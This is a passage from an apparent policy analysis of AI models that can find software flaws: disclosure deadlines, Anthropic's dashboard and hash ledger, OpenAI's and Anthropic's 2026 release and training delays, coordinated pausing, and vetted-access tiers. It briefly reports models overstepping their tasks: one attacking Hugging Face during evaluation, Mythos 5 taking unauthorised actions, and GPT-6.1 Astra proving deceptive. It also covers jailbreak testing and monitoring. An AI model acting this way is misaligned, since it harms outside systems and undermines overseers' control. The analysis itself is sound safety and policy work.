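| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install a fix | 90 days in all; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days; full details about 45 days after a fix | From January 2027, 30 days for critical and high severity and 45 for the rest; full details generally 30 days after a fix |

Project Zero is changing its deadlines in steps because software makers warned against a sudden change. They said some companies could miss the deadline so often that they would stop trying to meet it, and others could fix whichever flaw had the nearest deadline, even if they knew of worse ones.

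The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because severity determines how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. A fixed period is also easier to automate, which matters to a team that now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Anthropic's graded deadlines direct the maker's effort to the flaws where delay would do the most harm. That is sensible if the grades are right, but makers and finders often disagree about them, and Anthropic generally defers to the maker.

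All these deadlines have exceptions. Both organisations aim to publish within seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. Anthropic may give a maker 14 more days if it is close to a fix. Anthropic has also let deadlines slip. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some serious flaws were still unpublished after more than 90 days, and gives their maintainers another 30 days.

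The European Union has turned part of this custom into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, requires manufacturers to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. The duty to report flaws was due to start earlier, in September 2026. It requires manufacturers to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This rule therefore does not require an AI developer that finds thousands of unexploited flaws in other people's software to report them.

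### When a model finds flaws by the thousand

Coordinated disclosure developed when finding flaws was slow. In April 2026, under 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were fixed. Anthropic (2026) has since used a public dashboard to track what happens to the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software. The May figures for reports and fixes are the ones Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

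| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, from 6% to 12%. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, or 17%, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws straight to maintainers without this review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

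The 94% confirmation rate is encouraging, but it counts a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. The model's severity ratings have also been less accurate than in the small sample that contractors checked in April. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical.

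Critics read the November figures more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, just 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traced the difference between 217 and 629 to a narrower label in Anthropic's records. The 629 figure covers every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. VulnCheck also took about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) applies the duplicate label only when two of the company's own findings turn out to be the same bug.

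VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic. This might mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that private reporting worked, but the count alone is not enough to tell which.

The burden on maintainers is better established. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to fix, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings directly to participating projects. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes the arrival of 372 reports at one in the morning for radare2, a program that the developer pancake maintains largely alone, as a hobby. The project's rules call for fixing and publishing any known flaw within 24 hours. He tested every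 report and found no false alarms. Curl's maintainers, by contrast, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, according to VulnCheck.

Projects with more people to write fixes get through the work faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, which pancake estimates took more than 100 developers about two months. The security firm Trail of Bits reported 2,036 possible bugs to 70 projects, which adopted 466 fixes, or 23%. That rate is only roughly comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because the two programmes chose different projects and had different amounts of time. Still, an AI developer that wants its findings to protect people should probably spend as much on fixes as on the search.

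### A worked example of the backlog

An invented example shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose a model produces 1,000 possible flaws a week and human experts can check 250. After 13 weeks, or about 90 days, the model has produced 13,000 and the experts have checked 3,250, so 9,750 are waiting. If the experts check them in order of arrival, a flaw found that week will wait another 39 weeks. Each further week the model runs adds three weeks to the wait for newly found flaws.

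The 90-day period has not started for these flaws, because it runs from the day the maker receives the report. A strict deadline for the maker therefore doesn't limit how long the AI developer can hold a finding before reporting it. If another model finds the same flaw during those 39 weeks, its users may be able to attack software whose maker doesn't know about the problem.

Now suppose 90% of the checked flaws are real, so maintainers receive 225 reports a week. Suppose also that together they can fix 100 a week. A flaw reported in week *t* then waits 1.25*t* weeks for its fix. Maintainers start to miss a 90-day deadline on reports from the eleventh week, and a 30-day deadline on reports from the fourth. Doubling the number of experts would shorten the first queue, but maintainers would then receive 450 reports a week and start missing the deadlines much sooner.

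If a quarter of the findings are serious, the experts in the example can keep up with those by checking them first and leaving the rest. However, the findings have to be sorted before any human has seen them, so the experts must rely on the model's own severity grades.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

A developer that holds thousands of unpublished flaws is asking the public to trust that they exist. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its string, or to produce two documents with the same string.

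The finder writes up the flaw in a document *d*, computes the hash H(*d*) and publishes only the hash. Once the flaw is fixed or the deadline has passed, the finder publishes *d*. Anyone can then compute H(*d*) and compare it with the published hash. If they match, the finder must have had that exact document when it published the hash.

In April, Carlini and colleagues published a hash of a document describing the flaw in cloud software that Mythos Preview could not exploit, and promised to reveal the document later. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger with 7,349 entries. The documents behind them include the project's name, the location of the flaw, the technical details and the steps to reproduce it. This much detail also makes the documents hard to guess. If a document contained only a project's name, an outsider could hash the names of all well-known projects and look for a match.

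Publishing a hash proves little more than that the finder had the report. A finder can also hash a mistaken report, and by November Anthropic had withdrawn 419 entries from its ledger. Anthropic takes each entry's date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash was published or even computed, so an outsider who wants proof of when a hash appeared needs a copy of the ledger saved that day. The ledger also cannot show that a developer has listed everything it found.

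An AI developer could use the same technique for the results of dangerous-capability tests, publishing a hash of the report at the time and the report itself later. The hash would reveal nothing useful to attackers, and once the report was published, the public could check what the company had known and roughly when.

### When 90 days is too short

Some flaws lie in a design that many products share, so no single maker can repair them. CERT/CC allows a different disclosure date when a repair requires changing an established standard. Anthropic agrees on a separate timetable for such flaws, and for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. Project Zero has made only five exceptions in 12 years, including those for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

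AI models produced harder cases in 2026 by finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate to become a US standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could act quickly because nobody had deployed it yet. If banks, browsers and phones had relied on HAWK, each would have needed a replacement that worked with all the others, and 90 days would not have been nearly enough.

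A second case, in early December, concerned cryptography that people already use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reported that unpublished discoveries had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer standards, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If the finders published the details after 90 days, they would expose everyone who had not finished switching. Even after a completed switch, old secret messages remain at risk, because an attacker may have recorded them and can decrypt them later.

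The officials announced the remedy but kept the flaw secret. This works when the remedy already exists and does not reveal the flaw. A developer with a dangerous model can similarly tell everyone to install software fixes faster, without releasing the model or describing the flaws it has found.

### How a dangerous model differs from a flaw

The analogy between a software flaw and a dangerous model is weakest on the question of whom to tell. Curl's maintainers can repair a flaw in curl, but a model's hacking skill threatens nearly all software, so no single group can make all the repairs. BSI's *Cybersecurity multi party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* sets out procedures for flaws that affect many companies at once, but those companies can all receive a description of the same known flaw. An AI developer can tell companies only that its model will probably find flaws in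 their products, and somebody must run the model to learn which ones.

Telling software makers about flaws privately before making them public is still a good rule, but when a model can find the flaws, a warning alone is not enough. The developer must either use the model to search other people's software and report what it finds, as Anthropic does for open-source projects, or let the software makers use the model, as Anthropic does through Glasswing. Both take far more work than reporting one bug, and both leave out software makers that the developer never thinks to contact.

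Disclosure deadlines are harder to apply to AI models. In ordinary disclosure, the finder and the maker are different people, and the finder can publish over the maker's objections. A developer that discovers a dangerous skill in its own model is both finder and maker. Outsiders can't set a deadline unless the developer has given someone else access or a law requires it to report the finding. A deadline that the developer sets for itself also lacks the usual threat, because if it released the model on the promised day while most software was still unfixed, the harm would fall on the public.

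The reason for having a disclosure deadline also applies to AI models. Anthropic shortened its own disclosure deadline because different models increasingly find the same bugs. Rivals can also build models with similar abilities soon afterwards. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on some tests within a month. The real deadline is therefore the day a rival, or an open-weight model, offers the same skill without adequate safeguards. The developer cannot choose that date, but it can estimate it, publish the estimate and decide which software to repair first in the time available. A fixed 90-day deadline would be a poor substitute because the developer's lead could be much shorter or longer.

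Severity grades carry over to AI models more easily, and OpenAI already uses High and Critical thresholds to grade its models. But a maintainer can usually settle an argument about a flaw by reproducing it, whereas a model's grade can depend on the tester's budget. Silvanovich's objection also applies here, because a developer can know how dangerous a model is without knowing how soon others will have one like it.

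A software fix removes one flaw for good, but fixing flaws can't permanently remove the danger from a model that finds them, because programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. Even if software makers fixed all 37,966 items on Anthropic's list, they would have to run the search again on the next version of their software, and an attacker with a similar model could do the same.

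## Delaying release

Delay is the easiest of the six options, because the developer only has to keep the model off the market. But waiting changes neither the model nor the software it can attack, so a delay helps only if people use the time to reduce the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that calls to slow AI down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that period could not carry out cyberattacks, so there was little to study or defend against. A developer whose model can hack could use the time to improve its safeguards, test the model further, or let software makers fix flaws in their products.

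### What each use of the time requires

Improving safeguards requires staff and a standard for deciding when the work is done. After two incidents in July 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and its product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old work. This seems better than setting a fixed end date, which can pass before the safeguards are ready. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports a similar view from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who says slowing down means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a set period.

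Further tests need a lot of computing power and, ideally, outside testers. They also need a secure environment, because a model being tested for hacking skill can break into outside systems. In July, a model that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face. A developer may therefore have to spend the first part of a delay securing its test environment.

Software fixes depend on maintainers and users outside the company, who have no reason to hurry if the developer doesn't explain why it is delaying release. A public warning gives them a reason, but thieves also learn from it that the weights are worth stealing.

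The model's weights can still be stolen while its release is delayed. An attacker who copied them would have its hacking ability without the filters the developer was improving. The developer therefore also needs to fix weaknesses in its own network. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

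### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented delay over hacking ability. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the higher of its two thresholds for hacking. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and limits on the networks and tools the model could reach. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing a model of its own because of hacking ability.

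OpenAI had already begun to slow down because of the Hugging Face accident. It had stopped its strongest models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the accident, which did not involve Astra, and that it covered some of Astra's training. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* had earlier linked the pause to the evidence about Astra.

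On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still paused and that a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Because that run was for future versions of Astra, the pause delayed those versions more than Astra itself.

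OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Businesses came first so that they could deal with their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI also kept Astra's most advanced hacking functions for a smaller group.

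OpenAI had never published a release date, so the 27 days don't measure the delay. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) only that the release was late by "a certain number of weeks", first because everything had stopped after the Hugging Face accident and then because OpenAI took extra time on safety.

### What the delay cost and what changed

OpenAI did not say how much the delay cost. It wrote that the new security standards had taken substantial engineering work and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was the roughly 20% extra computing that monitoring needs. Both the extra computing and the inconvenience to customers continue after release, since the extra checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long jobs that have nothing to do with hacking.

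The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause.

By early September OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Staff had to stop any activity that set off the most serious kind of alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and placed tempting targets nearby. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra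 in none.

These results support the release, but they do not show how much the delay contributed. They compare Astra with an older model, and OpenAI did not publish Astra's scores from early August, so some of the difference may have existed before the warning. The changes to monitoring and isolation are easier to credit to the delay, because OpenAI described them as they happened.

Software outside OpenAI probably changed very little during the 27-day delay, which was shorter than most disclosure deadlines. The company was reporting two zero-days that Astra had used in a benchmark, but it had announced no large programme of repairs. OpenAI spent much of the delay making its own research systems safe enough for the model.

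OpenAI raised the alarm while Astra was still in development, so it had more options than a developer with a finished model. It could pause reinforcement learning and resume under new conditions, and it could keep training the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its assigned task. OpenAI attributes Astra's good behaviour to work at several stages, starting with pretraining, which a developer with a finished model can no longer change. A warning is therefore more useful during development than just before launch.

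### Delays for other reasons

OpenAI's next delay had a different cause. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of the model's behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) instead attributed the delay to security.

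If a model is dangerous because people could use it to attack software, repairing that software reduces the danger. Such repairs don't make a deceptive model less deceptive, so its developer has to retrain it or build another. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay, but news organisations differed on whether it applied to training or release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, wrote that the company was postponing training by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the release was delayed by six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a six-week delay to training, although the headline refers to the release.

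*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model". Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, so that Anthropic could improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Amodei added that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

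The confusion arose partly because the same essay disclosed two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers this delay. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Neither delay had a stated length. Of the three, the pause in release is closest to the choice a developer faces with a finished model, because the six-week delay concerns a model that did not exist yet.

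| Delay in 2026 | What the company held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face accident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Release of GPT-6 Astra | The accident, then extra safety work | "A certain number of weeks" |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Shelved; a later model came out in November |
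| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in July | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | Until the classifiers improve |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, according to Nolan. This doesn't prove that delay costs little, because the postponement left current products on sale and a lost launch would hurt revenue more directly.

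### How much a delay reduces the flaws

A simple model shows what a delay can do for the software that everyone else uses. Suppose the new model could exploit a certain set of flaws on the day its developer finishes it. Suppose also that each flaw has the same chance, about 1.1% a day, of disappearing because a maintainer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. The share of flaws still open after *t* days is then

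U(*t*) = e^(−*t*/90).

Half the flaws are gone after about 62 days. The last column of the table uses a slower rate, at which 12% of the flaws are gone after 90 days. This roughly matches the situation in November, when maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, although some reports were much older than others.

| Length of delay | Still open at the assumed rate | Still open at the slower rate |
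|---|---|---|
| 27 days | 74% | 96% |
| 45 days | 61% | 94% |
| 90 days | 37% | 88% |
| 180 days | 14% | 77% |

At the faster rate, a delay helps most in its early weeks. Repairs remove 63% of the original flaws in the first 90 days and 23% in the next 90. At the slower rate, most of the flaws remain even after half a year, so a developer could do more good by paying for repairs than by extending the delay. If nobody is fixing the flaws, all of them remain however long the developer waits.

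Defenders without access to the model or its findings can still search for flaws with older models, which Epoch AI judged to be very good at this already. But they will have more trouble telling which flaws the new model could turn into working attacks, and those are the ones to fix first.

A rival can end the benefit of delay early. If another company releases an equally capable model without good safeguards on day 60, attackers will find 51% of the flaws still open, even if the first developer had planned to wait 180 days. The developer usually won't know the rival's release date in advance. Suppose the rival is equally likely to release its model on any given day, and the average wait is 120 days. Even a developer willing to delay forever should then expect about 43% of the flaws to be open when the rival releases, compared with 26% if the release were certain to come on day 120. The expected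 share is higher because the rival may release early, when most of the flaws are still open.

The share of flaws left open after a delay can also make the delay look more protective than it is, because an attacker needs only one. If a product has 20 exploitable flaws, each with an independent 14% chance of surviving a 180-day delay, the chance that at least one survives is about 95%. With three such flaws, it is about 36%. A delay therefore protects software with few flaws much more than software with many, unless maintainers fix the worst flaws first.

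Finally, the model does not account for new code. If programmers add new flaws each day equal to 0.2% of the original number, the total levels off at 18% of that number, and delaying release further does not reduce it.

### The case against delay

The usual objection to delay is that rivals will keep developing their own models in the meantime, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. This is a serious worry because the gaps between companies are small. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up a large part of such a lead.

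RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the reasoning with numbers. Suppose a careful company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The argument depends entirely on the company's estimate of its own superiority, which every company has a motive to exaggerate.

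*Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, argues that a company should delay public release only if it also slows its development and internal use. The essay considers the greatest danger to be an AI that takes control, or helps a few people do so, and expects such an AI to be built with earlier models used inside a company. Delaying only the public release would not slow that internal work. The public would fall further behind what the company has, and governments and outside researchers would have less chance to understand the technology and respond.

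On this view, Anthropic mishandled Mythos. Its staff had been using the model since February, and the public had to wait until June even for a safer version. The author did not think a model of that level posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, and would tentatively have released it soon after training. The author also thought that giving it to selected partners did not solve the problem, because most of the benefits come from letting everyone see and use a model.

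The essay also warns that a later jump in ability may be larger after a delay. How much larger depends on how fast models improve. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. If a developer keeps improving a model at that rate while it waits and then releases the latest version, a six-week delay makes the manageable tasks about 23% longer than they would have been without the delay, and a six-month delay makes them 2.4 times as long. Defenders would notice the larger jump after six months, but a six-week delay hardly changes it. If the developer instead releases the original version, the larger jump comes with the next model.

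The author concedes that dangerous hacking ability is among the better reasons to delay a release. Delaying the first models that could cause a catastrophe through misuse probably lowers the risk in the short term, though the effect over one to five years is less clear. Wider access helps more people defend themselves, but it also lets rivals use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the author considers possibly the biggest drawback of public release. A company that has learned to delay a launch may also find it easier to delay internal use later.

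The essay is most persuasive about long delays in which the developer privately keeps building stronger models. Its argument is weaker against a delay of a month or two in which defenders get the model and software makers repair flaws, because the gap between the developer's models and public ones stays small and the repairs last. OpenAI partly met the essay's condition in August by slowing training and internal use as well as the release. Anthropic also partly met it in November.

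However, outsiders may be unable to tell a real slowdown from an ordinary gap between projects. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to fine-tuning them, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose such a public pretence. A stronger answer is that Anthropic has embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access similar to an employee's, who could check what the company's computers were doing.

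### Proposals to delay together

Rivals could also pause, which would address the main objection that they will carry on while one developer delays. *Coordinated pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) describes how this might work. In this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers then study the ability and put protections in place, and they resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

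Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions. They could also share a single auditor that tests all their models, and all pause if any model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett discuss antitrust law as one obstacle, since regulators may object when competitors agree to hold back their products.

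Events in August 2026 came close to a trial of the voluntary version, with mixed results. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down that summer, but without any agreement to do so. OpenAI announced a dangerous ability and paused some of its work. A week later, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Nolan (2026) then reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had done so because of its own incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5.

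Amodei has since asked for rules that would bind everyone. In September he proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law prevents this. Democratic governments would then seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for legislation and repeated that he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. One of his proposals would block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to a cap on the computing power used for AI research, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

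Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic can lead other developers by example alone. Amodei hopes that responsible practices will spread as rivals compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but thinks that Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that its efforts to stay ahead also push others to race faster. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further.

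Amodei also wants developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before they use a much stronger model to help build its successor. They could still release the model to the public during that time. This might narrow the gap warned about in *Beware delaying public deployment*, which suggests that companies release the most capable models before using them for AI research. The wait alone would do little about hacking. A developer would have to spend it searching other people's software for flaws, and at the faster rate in the model above, 51% of the flaws would still be open after 60 days and 37% after 90.

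Anthropic is trying a much shorter version on its own. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and has said the period may get longer.

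## Giving the model only to vetted defenders

Delaying release protects people only if somebody repairs software in the meantime, and the model itself may be the best tool for finding the flaws. A developer can therefore keep the model from the public but give it to vetted defenders, who maintain important software or guard important networks. They can then find and fix flaws while attackers still lack the same ability. Policy researchers call this differential access because defenders get a dangerous ability earlier or with fewer restrictions than other people.

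The approach suits hacking better than it suits most other dangerous skills. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis in the American law and policy journal Just Security, argues that defenders can use AI to repair flaws on a large scale almost as readily as attackers can use it to break in. It adds that other kinds of risk may need a different response.

Giving defenders a head start reduces the danger only if they fix the vulnerabilities they find, nobody leaks the model to attackers, and no competitor soon releases a model with the same ability to the public. The developer can guard against leaks, but repairs depend mostly on other organisations, and the length of the head start depends on competitors.

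### How Project Glasswing started and grew

Anthropic named eleven partners when it announced Project Glasswing in April. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four make hardware (Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom) and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

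Members could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. They could also use it for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic asked members to share what they learned with each other where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups: $2.5 million to the security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The donations are small compared with the credits, but unlike credits they can pay for people's time, which maintainers need more than additional bug reports.

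On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were chosen because of the damage an attack on them could do, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the new members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

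In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's hacking abilities through other companies' security products. It also created a $35 million fund, again in credits, for open-source developers, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes.

### Anthropic's three access tiers

Until October, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program as a separate scheme alongside Glasswing. It loosened the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On the public models, these safeguards block most hacking work, including much that is legitimate. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the company was merging the two schemes into one with three tiers. Every tier now includes the Mythos models from 5.1 onwards. The tiers differ in how much hacking work the safeguards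 allow and in what applicants must prove, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
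| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access must show that it does this work professionally, with evidence such as staff certifications, a recent credit for finding a flaw or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and uses logins that resist phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up their passwords. Anthropic uses software to enforce some of the rules, such as the limits on users, but relies on the organisation's word for others.

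Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must describe authorised work they cannot do in the Red Team tier. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier.

All three tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and interference in elections. Anthropic normally logs members' use of the models to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt for internal work. Approval covers a member's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Those clients may not query the model directly.

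The scheme has become much more open since April, when only about 50 organisations outside Anthropic had Mythos Preview. Before the October change, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain vetted American organisations, according to the Korean forum post *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Now an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can apply for a Mythos model and may get an answer in two days. Defense Access does not cover writing new attack tools, so protection at this level depends on safeguards as well as vetting.

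### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published the same month as the Glasswing announcement, rejected confining such models to a very small number of approved partners. It argued that attackers would not wait, because existing models were already useful to them, and that the best response was to equip trusted defenders faster than criminals could adapt. OpenAI therefore sold its main model to everyone, with filters, and relaxed the filters for users it had checked.

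OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access that existed in May with a request for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless checks instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote and documented the exploit but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, prepared the live attack and tried it on a test service. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. It had mainly trained the model to refuse less.

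OpenAI reviews applicants' credentials and planned uses, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. From June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on stronger account security. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing.

OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak Trusted Access and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defensive work and is open to individual adults and organisations. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is open only to organisations, which need further approval to use the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. In both tiers, an administrator must enable the relaxed filters before they take effect, and paying OpenAI more does not guarantee approval.

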